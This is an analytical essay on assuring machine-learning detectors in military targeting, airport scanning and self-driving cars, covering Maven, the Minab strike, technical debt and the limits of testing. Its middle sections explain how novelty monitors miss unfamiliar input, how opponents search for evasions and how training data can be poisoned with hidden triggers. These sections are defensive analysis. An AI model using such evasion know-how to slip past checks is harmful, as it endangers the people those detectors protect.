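These figures support little more than the general point that accuracy depends heavily on conditions. The accounts that repeat them omit the number of images and whether a false detection counted as an error. The overall figure also depends on the mix of conditions. If a quarter of the images came from bad conditions, with an accuracy of 30%, then accuracy on the rest was 70%. If half did, it was 90%. A commander therefore can't work out from "about 60%" how Maven will perform on a clear day.

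Retraining can correct for a known change in conditions. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that in early 2022, Maven's models were not suited to Ukraine, snow or tanks. US staff collected more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the models overnight. The models then began to find targets. This success depended on new examples being readily available and on people noticing that the old models were failing.

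Moving the models to other equipment has been harder. Manson says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the autonomous drones the Pentagon is developing. Maven models adapted to recognise Chinese destroyers from a drone sometimes did so, but late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the models to several types of drone held the project back. Some officials argue that lower accuracy would be acceptable at sea, in an area that civilian ships have had time to leave. Limiting the models to such an area is a reasonable use of an operational design domain, provided the ships have actually left.

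### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Accuracy figures do not measure what happens to people when armed forces use a recogniser. Shabibi (2026) looked for evidence of this in the records of Airwars, a non-profit that documents civilian harm. Airwars published the study, *Maven's dawn*, on 18 November 2026, alongside a partner version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). According to Manson's reporting, Maven's models reached a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017. The study compares the two years before that month with the two years after it.

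The US military does not publish a full list of its strikes, so Airwars compiles its own. The Intercept (2020) lists the sources as official statements, news reports, photographs, videos, social media posts and internal documents that journalists obtained. Bot Mutiny gives the counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
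| Strikes with civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the additional strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike. The change from 1 in 7 (roughly 9 of 64 strikes) to 1 in 5 (a little over 31 of 153) could easily have arisen by chance.

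The number of strikes may have risen because Maven found more targets, which was one of its purposes, but the rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in President Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first four and 51 in President Biden's four. Strikes fell under Biden while the US military was extending its use of Maven, so the number of strikes seems to follow policy more closely than the use of Maven.

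The counts themselves are also in some doubt. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) took 329 likely strikes from Airwars' records, of which the US military had acknowledged 245. Hiiraan Online points out that some entries have only one source, or are attributed to the US because of references to "international partners". The official figures are no more reliable. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. Errors of this kind would distort the comparison only if the completeness of reporting changed after 2017, which is possible.

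The study therefore does not establish that Maven caused any of the deaths. The Intercept acknowledges this, calling it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi's other conclusion, that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm, is correct but weak, since the same data could not have revealed a modest reduction. Iraq and Syria cannot serve as a comparison because Maven arrived there in the same month. The study also does not test distribution shift, because the first models had trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, which was therefore better represented in their training data than most countries.

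One case in the study shows that an accuracy figure can leave out whether a detected object is a threat. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. Similarly, the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, reportedly resulted from outdated records rather than poor recognition.

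### Monitors for unfamiliar input

Because a detector's confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar images, engineers can add a monitor, or novelty detector, to flag images that are too unlike the training data. In a common design, developers run the training images through the detector's network and record the outputs of one of its last layers, a list of numbers for each image. In service, the monitor computes the same list for each new image and flags the image if its list is more than a threshold distance from the nearest recorded ones. Another design runs several separately trained networks and flags images on which they disagree.

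A third idea is to train a model to estimate how probable an image is and flag the improbable ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found a serious problem with this in 2019. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the kind of photograph they were trained on.

In a broader comparison, the 2023 benchmark OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested dozens of methods for detecting unfamiliar data and found none that was best throughout. New objects that resembled familiar ones were much harder to detect than obviously different ones. The methods also performed poorly when the test included familiar objects under changed conditions, such as blur. Yucen Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of these methods measure the wrong thing, because they rely on features that the network learned only for telling known classes apart. These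 experiments used everyday photographs, so their error rates do not apply directly to scanners or weapons. For military systems, the National Academies similarly conclude that models cannot robustly detect unfamiliar data.

A monitor has its own misses and false alarms. Suppose one image in 100 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 80% of the unfamiliar images and 5% of the familiar ones. Among 10,000 images, it raises 575 alarms, 80 of them correct, and misses 20 unfamiliar images. On a camera that takes ten frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means an interruption every two seconds on average. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts, but this delays its reaction.

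Other monitors compare totals over a longer period to detect gradual changes. If a scanner flags 5% of 10,000 bags a day, it raises about 500 alarms, and chance alone will rarely move that number by more than about 50. A fault that pushes the share to 6% would therefore show up within a day or two. But if one bag in a million contains a threat, a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 50% would remove only about one alarm every 200 days, which is too few to notice. To detect such a change, staff have to put known test objects through the scanner regularly.

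The National Academies recommend testing monitors by making the ML component fail on purpose and checking whether the monitor reacts. This test can reveal a monitor that does nothing, but it can't show that the monitor would react to a kind of failure the testers did not think of.

### Opponents who search for failures

A smuggler or an enemy army looks for the conditions in which a detector fails, unlike snow, which falls regardless of the detector's weaknesses. Average accuracy on a random sample does not measure the risk of deliberate evasion.

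Suppose a detector misses 1% of threats, and an opponent can test different arrangements of one threat against a copy of the detector. If each arrangement has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the opponent has a 63% chance of finding one that works within 100 tries, and a 99% chance within 500. The opponent can then use that arrangement every time, so the miss rate against this opponent could be close to 100%, even though the detector still misses only 1% of a random sample of threats. Similar arrangements tend to fail together, which slows a blind search, but a real opponent can learn from each result and search more efficiently.

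Experiments have confirmed that altered or specially made physical objects can cause recognition errors. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues made small alterations to a real stop sign, and a network then misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in 85% of the frames from a moving car. Thys and colleagues showed in 2019 that a person holding a specially designed printed picture could go undetected by a camera-based person detector. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that specially made objects in a bag caused X-ray detectors to miss many prohibited items they would otherwise have found.

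Older forms of deception, such as camouflage, also work. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front, because they "are all still camouflaged". This is one manufacturer's estimate, but he has a commercial reason to overstate the figure. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open.

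An opponent may also tamper with the training data so that the detector works normally until a particular trigger appears. The National Academies consider it infeasible to test for every possible trigger and recommend restricting access to the data and the model.

A system can perform well on average and still be vulnerable to an opponent. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, and reported in 2023 that this program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged badly. A strong amateur then learned to do the same without a computer's help.

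In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo: training on positions from the attack, training through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of network. Some of the defended versions resisted the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on it. Go ought to be an easy case, because the rules never change, the program has perfect information about the board, and KataGo had learned by playing against an opponent from the start. Baggage scanners and target recognisers have none of these advantages.

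### How much access and how many attempts attackers have

The attackers in these experiments had a great deal of help. Eykholt and colleagues could inspect the network they were attacking, and the program that beat KataGo could be trained against a copy of it for as long as necessary. A smuggler normally has neither the scanner nor its software, and a failed attempt may end in arrest. For someone who has to guess and gets only one attempt, the ordinary miss rate is a reasonable estimate of the risk.

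Results for attackers without access to the target system partly support this. Without further training, the program trained against KataGo won only a few per cent of its games against two other strong Go programs. Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars. Some worked every time on one function of one car, but most did much worse than the original papers suggested. One reason was that many cars keep a sign in memory after recognising it, so an attack has to work for longer.

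Even a low success rate may still be too high, however. Suppose an attack developed on a different detector works 5% of the time. If the target detector normally misses 1% of threats, the attack makes a miss five times as likely. An organisation that can make 20 independent attempts has a 64% probability of succeeding at least once.

The number of attempts an attacker gets at evading detection varies widely between systems. The argument that attackers get few attempts is strongest for airports, which control access to their scanners and keep the detection criteria secret. Anyone can buy a car and test it on a private road for months. An army has thousands of vehicles to hide and learns from the ones the enemy hits, and the camouflage in Ukraine required no access to anyone's software. One stolen or captured unit can also end secrecy for every unit of that version, because they all contain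 the same network.

Assessors can allow for these differences by specifying the attacker's level of access, number of attempts and amount of time. A separate team could then attack the detector within those limits and report how often it succeeded alongside the ordinary miss rate. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the detector is robust, since the reinforced Go programs also withstood the attacks their developers already knew.

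## Technical debt: why each change puts earlier evidence in doubt

A developer who learns that snow or a new kind of camouflage defeats a detector will usually want to retrain it. The retrained detector may well be better, but most of the old one's test results no longer apply to it, so somebody has to pay for new tests or do without them. Software engineers call such postponed costs and risks technical debt, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A team saves time now, for example by leaving old code in place or skipping a test, but every later change takes longer and is more likely to go wrong.

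*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes how ML adds to technical debt. It cites a conventional software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. An ML system can have all the problems of ordinary code, plus others in the connections between its data, its models and the systems around them, where a code reviewer won't see them.

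The paper is an essay based on experience at Google and contains no measurements. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and sorts the debts into 31 types, which it links to six safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. The review shows that the problems are widely known, but it does not show how often they cause harm.

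### How debt builds up around a threat detector

Sculley and colleagues sum up entanglement as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose developers add 5,000 images of ceramic knives to the training set, intending to change only how the detector responds to those knives. (All examples under this heading are invented.) Training adjusts all the weights together, so the detector may become worse at finding pistols.

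Using several detectors doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a scanner raises an alarm if either of two detectors does. Each detector misses 10% of threats, and their errors are independent, so together they miss 1%. The developers then retrain the first detector on the second one's images. It now misses only 5%, but the second detector misses all of those threats too. The scanner's miss rate rises from 1% to 5%, even though the first detector improved and the second didn't change.

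Correction layers can introduce errors when somebody improves the model they correct. Suppose a detector scores bags with laptops 0.2 too high. Retraining is expensive, so a developer adds a small second model that recognises laptops and subtracts 0.2. A year later, another team retrains the main detector and fixes the fault. The second model still subtracts 0.2, so a gun next to a laptop scores 0.5 instead of 0.7 and raises no alarm at a threshold of 0.6. Sculley and colleagues warn that if developers stack several corrections, improving any one model can make the whole system worse. They recommend teaching the main model to make the correction itself, or accepting the expense of a separate model.

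People can also use a detector's output without its developers knowing. An airport might read the scanner's logged scores and swab every bag that scores above 0.4 for traces of explosive. If an update lowers all the scores, staff will swab fewer bags, and the developers won't know they caused this. Restricting access to the scores would force such users to identify themselves.

Data sources can change without warning, and even an improvement can do harm. Suppose a scanner reports densities 3% too low, and the detector has learned to associate a reading of 97 with an explosive whose true value is 100. The manufacturer then corrects the error, so the explosive now reads 100, which the detector associates with something harmless. Developers can guard against this by using a frozen copy of a data source until they have checked the new version, but the copy goes out of date.

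Finally, a detector can influence its own future training data. Staff open the bags that raise an alarm and record what they find, but they rarely open the others. If developers label the unopened bags as harmless and retrain the detector on them, any unopened bag that contains a gun becomes an example of a harmless bag. Sculley and colleagues suggest choosing some of the data at random to weaken such feedback loops. Threats are so rare in baggage that a random selection would contain few of them, so planting known test objects is more practical.

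Feedback can also pass through the outside world. If a new detector finds more knives in cabin bags, smugglers may switch to checked bags, and the detector there will have to detect threats that were previously rare in those bags.

### A better detector with an old threshold

Sculley and colleagues also warn that a threshold set by hand may be wrong once the model has changed. In the following invented example, an airport replaces its detector with a better one that happens to give lower scores:

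| Detector | Threshold | Threats detected | Harmless bags that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.60 | 92 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| New | 0.60 | 85 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| New | 0.45 | 96 in 100 | 5 in 100 |

The new detector separates threats from harmless items better than the old one. At the same false-alarm rate, it finds 96 in 100 threats instead of 92. But if the airport keeps the threshold of 0.6, the number of missed threats rises from 8 to 15 in 100. Staff would see an apparent improvement in their daily statistics, because false alarms have fallen by four-fifths and real threats are too rare for anyone to notice the extra misses.

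The developers can easily find the right threshold by running the new detector on, say, 10,000 ordinary bags and choosing the score that 500 of them exceed. Confirming that the detector then finds 96 threats in 100 is harder, because it requires threats the developers have not used before. The airport's swabbing rule would also need a new threshold, but people may have forgotten that the rule exists.

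Sculley and colleagues mention a method that sets thresholds automatically from validation data, so that nobody can forget the step.

### What carries over after retraining

For assurance purposes, a retrained network is a new component even if the program that runs it is the same, because any of its weights may have changed.

When the network's weights change, the hazard analysis, requirements and operational design domain carry over if the system's use has not changed. So do the tests of the conveyor and of conventional software that doesn't depend on the network's scores. The test images and their labels are still valid, although developers who have seen the results may tune the next version to those images. The measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and calibration do not carry over, and neither do formal proofs about the old weights. A novelty detector that relies on recordings of the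 network's internal outputs needs new recordings.

Each model update also requires a new test of resistance to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how a new model can fail on deliberately altered inputs that the old one withstood.

Programmers check changes by repeating earlier tests, a practice called regression testing. This works well for ordinary code because they can usually trace which parts a change could affect. If nobody has changed an aircraft's landing-gear warning or anything it depends on, its earlier test results still hold. But retraining a neural network could change any part of it, and each repeated test checks only the network's response to one image.

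An update can improve a detector's average performance and still make it miss threats it used to find. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case a "negative flip" if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of test cases that are negative flips. In the threshold example, the new detector might find the same 92 threats as before and four more. Or it might find all eight that the old one missed and miss four that the old one found. Both versions detect 96 in 100, but if the four newly missed threats are all the same model of plastic pistol, a smuggler can get that pistol past the second version every time. Developers therefore need to compare the old and new detectors case by case and look at what the negative flips have in common.

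*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on the old and new data together still leads to a high rate of negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that some affect images on which confidence was high, so they are not confined to borderline cases. A rule that allowed no negative flips would block most updates, so developers have to decide which flips they can accept, preferably before they see the results.

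### Waiting for tests or installing the update

Repeating every test after each update is slow and expensive, and the old detector stays in use with its known flaws until the tests are finished. Suppose, for example, that smugglers start to use a new weapon. The current detector misses 50% of these weapons and 8% of other threats. An update would miss only 10% of the new weapons, but without full tests there is a 5% chance that it contains a hidden fault that raises its miss rate on other threats to 30%.

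Installing the update immediately reduces the miss rate for the new weapon by 40 percentage points. For other threats, a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would add 22 points raises the expected miss rate by 1.1 points. The airport should therefore install the update without waiting if more than about 2.7% of smuggling attempts involve the new weapon. If the chance of a fault were 50%, the threshold would be about 22%. The decision depends heavily on the chance of a fault, which nobody knows without testing.

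Some testing can happen without delaying the update everywhere. An airport can run the new detector silently next to the old one and compare their alarms, which reveals a change in false alarms within days but provides little evidence about threat detection. Releasing the update at a few airports first would limit the damage from a bad update, because a fault in the weights affects every scanner that uses them. How long an update takes also depends on which changes need an authority's approval.

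### Airport scanners with algorithms from other companies

The TSA was trying to shorten this process in the late 2010s. In *TSA Machine Learning Opportunities*, a presentation to industry, Cartwright (2018) said that threats were evolving continuously, but new capabilities were slow to develop because each manufacturer had its own designs and interfaces. One project to detect more explosives and prohibited items with CT scanners was planned to last 24 months. The TSA wanted ML specialists from outside the scanner industry to supply algorithms, but manufacturers used proprietary image formats, so it required manufacturers to support a common format called DICOS.

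A year later, Sandia National Laboratories described a trial of this approach with body scanners. An online competition to detect threats in body scans attracted hundreds of entrants and produced eight winners. Sandia packaged the winning algorithms in standard software and ran them on a prototype scanner. Its presentation concluded that the TSA could now "continuously update and improve" its recognition algorithms. The trial showed that an outside developer's algorithm can run on someone else's scanner, but being able to install a new version quickly does not mean that anyone can quickly show it is safe.

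Splitting the work between companies also creates an unstable data source. The scanner's manufacturer controls the images, another company trains the detector on them, and an update to the scanner can disrupt the detector. The European list of approved detectors deals with this by naming the scanner model and the algorithm version together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With four scanner models and three developers who each release two algorithm versions a year, there are 24 combinations to test annually, even if no manufacturer changes its scanner software.

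### The Minab school strike

A system that depends on an outdated record can do great harm even if no ML component makes a mistake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that 157 people died, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 had died.

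The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites satellite images showing that a wall went up to separate the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The US target database still classified the site as military in 2026.

An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. These were failures of conventional software and of the organisation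 that used it.

The New Indian Express, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, describes how the wrong entry then passed through the targeting process. Planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets and used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and set priorities. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders also reviewed the proposed target, and confidence that it was military remained high throughout. Their agreement was weak evidence because they all relied on the same mistaken classification. US Central Command, which was responsible for the strikes, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site.

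Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blame the people who compiled and checked the target lists. By this account, the compound was probably on a list the military had built up over decades, and AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Maven recommended the school as one of the sites for the first day and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Both accounts could be true, because Maven could have recommended a site that was already on an old list.

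The accounts also differ on how the military used Claude, a language model, within Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

A more important disagreement is over who should have checked the records. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in them, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The company has since built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target. If both accounts are accurate, those staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

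The reporting does not establish that an ML component made an error. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects, which is poor in some conditions, would not have mattered if the system took the classification from the database. Most of what the press knows about the official inquiry comes from unnamed officials, and the full findings are unpublished. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). As of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date, and EconoTimes cited a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

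A better recogniser alone would not have corrected the record. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues recommended monitoring every source that feeds an ML system and passing any alert to that system. In Minab's case, the analyst's 2019 note would have had to block the target, or at least send it back for review.

### Proposals for continuous assurance

Continuous assurance means updating the evidence for a system as the system changes, so that engineers don't have to start again each time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence is valid. After a change, engineers would replace only the evidence whose assumptions no longer hold. If an updated component still meets its "interface contract" (what it guarantees to the rest of the system), engineers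 might need to retest only that component.

To be useful, the contract would have to specify what the scores mean as well as their format, for instance that 5% of harmless bags score above 0.6. The new detector in the threshold example still outputs a number between 0 and 1, so it would satisfy a contract that specified only the format, even though the system now misses almost twice as many threats. According to the agenda, rules for deciding which evidence remains valid after an update still have to be developed.

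Another proposal limits the update instead of repeating the tests. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) calculates a region around the current weights within which the network provably meets a stated specification. If retraining moves the weights outside the region, the method moves them back to its edge. In a simplified case, if one weight may lie between 0.40 and 0.42 and retraining moves it to 0.45, the method resets it to 0.42. A small region allows hardly any learning. Because nobody can specify a weapon formally, a proof for a weapon detector could cover only its performance on a set of labelled images.

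Methods that reduce negative flips have experimental support. The method in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* consistently reduced them on two public image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while maintaining or improving accuracy. Both collections contain everyday photographs, so a developer of baggage scanners would have to repeat the experiment with images of threats.

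Live monitoring can catch some bad updates quickly. Sculley and colleagues suggest setting limits on how often a system acts and alerting staff when it exceeds them. A lower limit is just as useful for a threat detector. In the threshold example, alarms per 10,000 bags fall from about 500 to about 100. Alerting staff when the number drops below 400 would expose the wrong threshold within a day, but it would not reveal that the detector had stopped detecting one kind of plastic pistol.

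Armed forces want to update AI models much faster than current certification allows. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, contrasts military hardware, which governments buy over decades, with AI models that have to change within days or hours. It proposes a continuous cycle of design, simulation, testing and monitoring, using methods from civilian industries such as car manufacturing. Its timetable includes a demonstration in 2027 to 2029 of incremental certification, in which each update needs only partial reapproval, and trials of the whole cycle under realistic military conditions in 2029 to 2030.

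## Why testing cannot find every critical defect before deployment

Each new version of a detector needs new tests, and the number needed depends on how rare failures must be. A few dozen trials can show that a detector misses fewer than one threat in ten, but no practical amount of testing can show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. A critical defect is a flaw that can cause death or serious injury or let a dangerous threat through. Such a defect may be too rare to appear in testing but still cause harm once thousands of copies of the detector are in use.

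### The rule of three

Suppose testers present a detector with *n* threats and it finds them all. If its true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, testers reject every miss rate that would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

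Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

By the rule of three, testers need to run about 3,000 threats without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. If the test plan allows one miss, they need about 4,700 threats, and if it allows two, about 6,300.

The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a detector that passes is good enough. Many good detectors would also fail. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of finding all 3,000 threats. To have a 95% chance of passing, a detector could miss no more than about one threat in 58,000.

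The rule also depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. Three thousand scans of the same ten pistols are closer to ten trials than to 3,000.
- The test contains the same mix of threats and conditions as real use.
- The developers have not tuned the detector to the test images.
- The testers notice every miss.
- The detector does not change afterwards.

### Four hundred combinations

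A test with 3,000 threats supports a claim only about the average miss rate. Suppose an authority wants the same assurance for each combination of 20 threat types, five container types and four scanner models. There are 400 combinations, and testing them with 3,000 trials each takes 1.2 million trials. At two minutes a trial, one team would need 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years, and would have to start again after the next retraining.

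Testers could run fewer trials if success in one combination counted as evidence for the others. They do rely on this kind of reasoning, since a detector that finds a pistol in a suitcase will probably find it in a rucksack too. But this assumes that the network generalises across combinations, and spreading the trials thinly hardly tests that assumption. If testers spread 3,000 trials at random over the 400 combinations, each gets an average of 7.5. A detector that misses 10% of the threats in one combination and none in the others then has a 47% chance of passing, even though its miss rate in that combination is 100 times the limit and an opponent who discovers the weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

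### The classic limits on reliability testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what this arithmetic means for conventional aircraft software that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. After *T* hours without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*T* on the hourly failure rate. To demonstrate the required rate, one computer would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand computers running day and night would still need 34 years. These figures assume a constant failure rate, realistic inputs and software that does not change during the test.

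Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but supporting a claim about such low rates still takes far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by vote. The reliability estimate then assumes that the versions fail independently, but experiments had shown that separate teams sometimes make the same mistakes, and confirming independence at such low rates would also take too many hours of testing.

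Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine an assessor's prior beliefs with the test results. An assessor who starts out ignorant might treat all failure rates as equally plausible. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is then

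*T* / (*T* + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To have a 99.9% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failure, a system needs 9,990 hours of failure-free testing. These figures assume a constant failure rate, realistic test conditions and unchanged software. An assessor who wants to claim higher reliability from the same hours of testing has to start with more confidence in the system, based on something other than the test.

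Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, which would take 100 cars averaging 25 mph around the clock about 12.5 years. Measuring the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. These figures assume that every mile is equally risky, that the test roads represent the roads the cars will use later, and that the software stays the same.

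The same arithmetic gives very different answers for the systems described earlier:

| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| A weapon detector misses fewer than 1 threat in 1,000 | 3,000 threats |
| Pai's taxiing aid misses a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations | 15,000 taxi operations |
| Durand's runway detector fails on fewer than 1 approach in 10,000 | 30,000 approaches |
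| A self-driving fleet causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers | 275 million miles |
| The aircraft's pitch angle is dangerously wrong on fewer than 1 approach in a billion | 3 billion approaches |

The first three are expensive but possible. The trials for the taxiing aid have to be whole encounters, not single camera frames.

### Why fixing the defects found may change little

Testers find defects for developers to fix, but further rounds of testing eventually stop making the system much safer. Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, collected data that explain why. He studied faults in nine large IBM products, all conventional software, and estimated how long one machine would run on average before each fault caused a problem. For about a third of the faults, the estimate was around 5,000 years. Only about 2% of the faults would appear within about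 five years, but they caused most of the failures that customers experienced.

IBM learned about the 5,000-year faults only because it had so many customers. Across 5,000 machines, such a fault causes about one failure a year. Adams concluded that customers gained little by installing fixes for rare faults in advance, partly because a fix can introduce a new fault.

Adams's figures are encouraging for early testing, which removes the few common faults and with them most of the failures. The remaining risk then comes from a large number of rare faults. An invented detector shows how this works. It has ten common defects, each of which makes it miss one threat in 1,000, and 1,000 rare defects, each of which makes it miss one in 100,000. The common defects add up to a miss rate of 1%, and so do the rare ones. The developers fix every defect that causes a miss in testing:

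| Threats tested so far | Common defects left | Rare defects left | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.00% |
| 3,000 | About 0.5 | About 970 | 1.02% |
| 6,000 | Almost none | About 942 | 0.94% |
| 230,000 | None | About 100 | 0.10% |

Testing on the first 3,000 threats halves the miss rate. Testing on the next 3,000 reduces it by only 0.08 percentage points, even though the developers find and fix nearly 30 more defects. The example is optimistic because it assumes that each fix removes one defect and adds none, which retraining does not guarantee.

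### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo operates driverless taxis. Its recalls are a public record of defects found after release, and the best-documented one concerns school buses. In Georgia and Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. A local television station broadcast a video, and on 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's system had driven over 100 million miles by July and was adding about two million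 a week. The agency therefore thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

School districts reported more cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Atlanta's schools counted six between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, as NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving while students travel to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall.

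Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after updating the software in all of them between 5 and 17 November. It explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had features to stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

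The car had therefore detected the bus but then made the wrong decision. A test of how well the cars recognise school buses could have produced a perfect score without revealing the defect. The report does not specify whether the prediction method was an ML component. Either way, the case is an example of entanglement, because the priority-vehicle features were older than the August release but, according to Waymo, caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed. Waymo's explanation may not cover every incident, because Atlanta's count starts in May and the August release cannot have caused any incident that happened before it.

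Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the update. In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs school transport in Austin, lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. "After that, they had another two or three violations," he says in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

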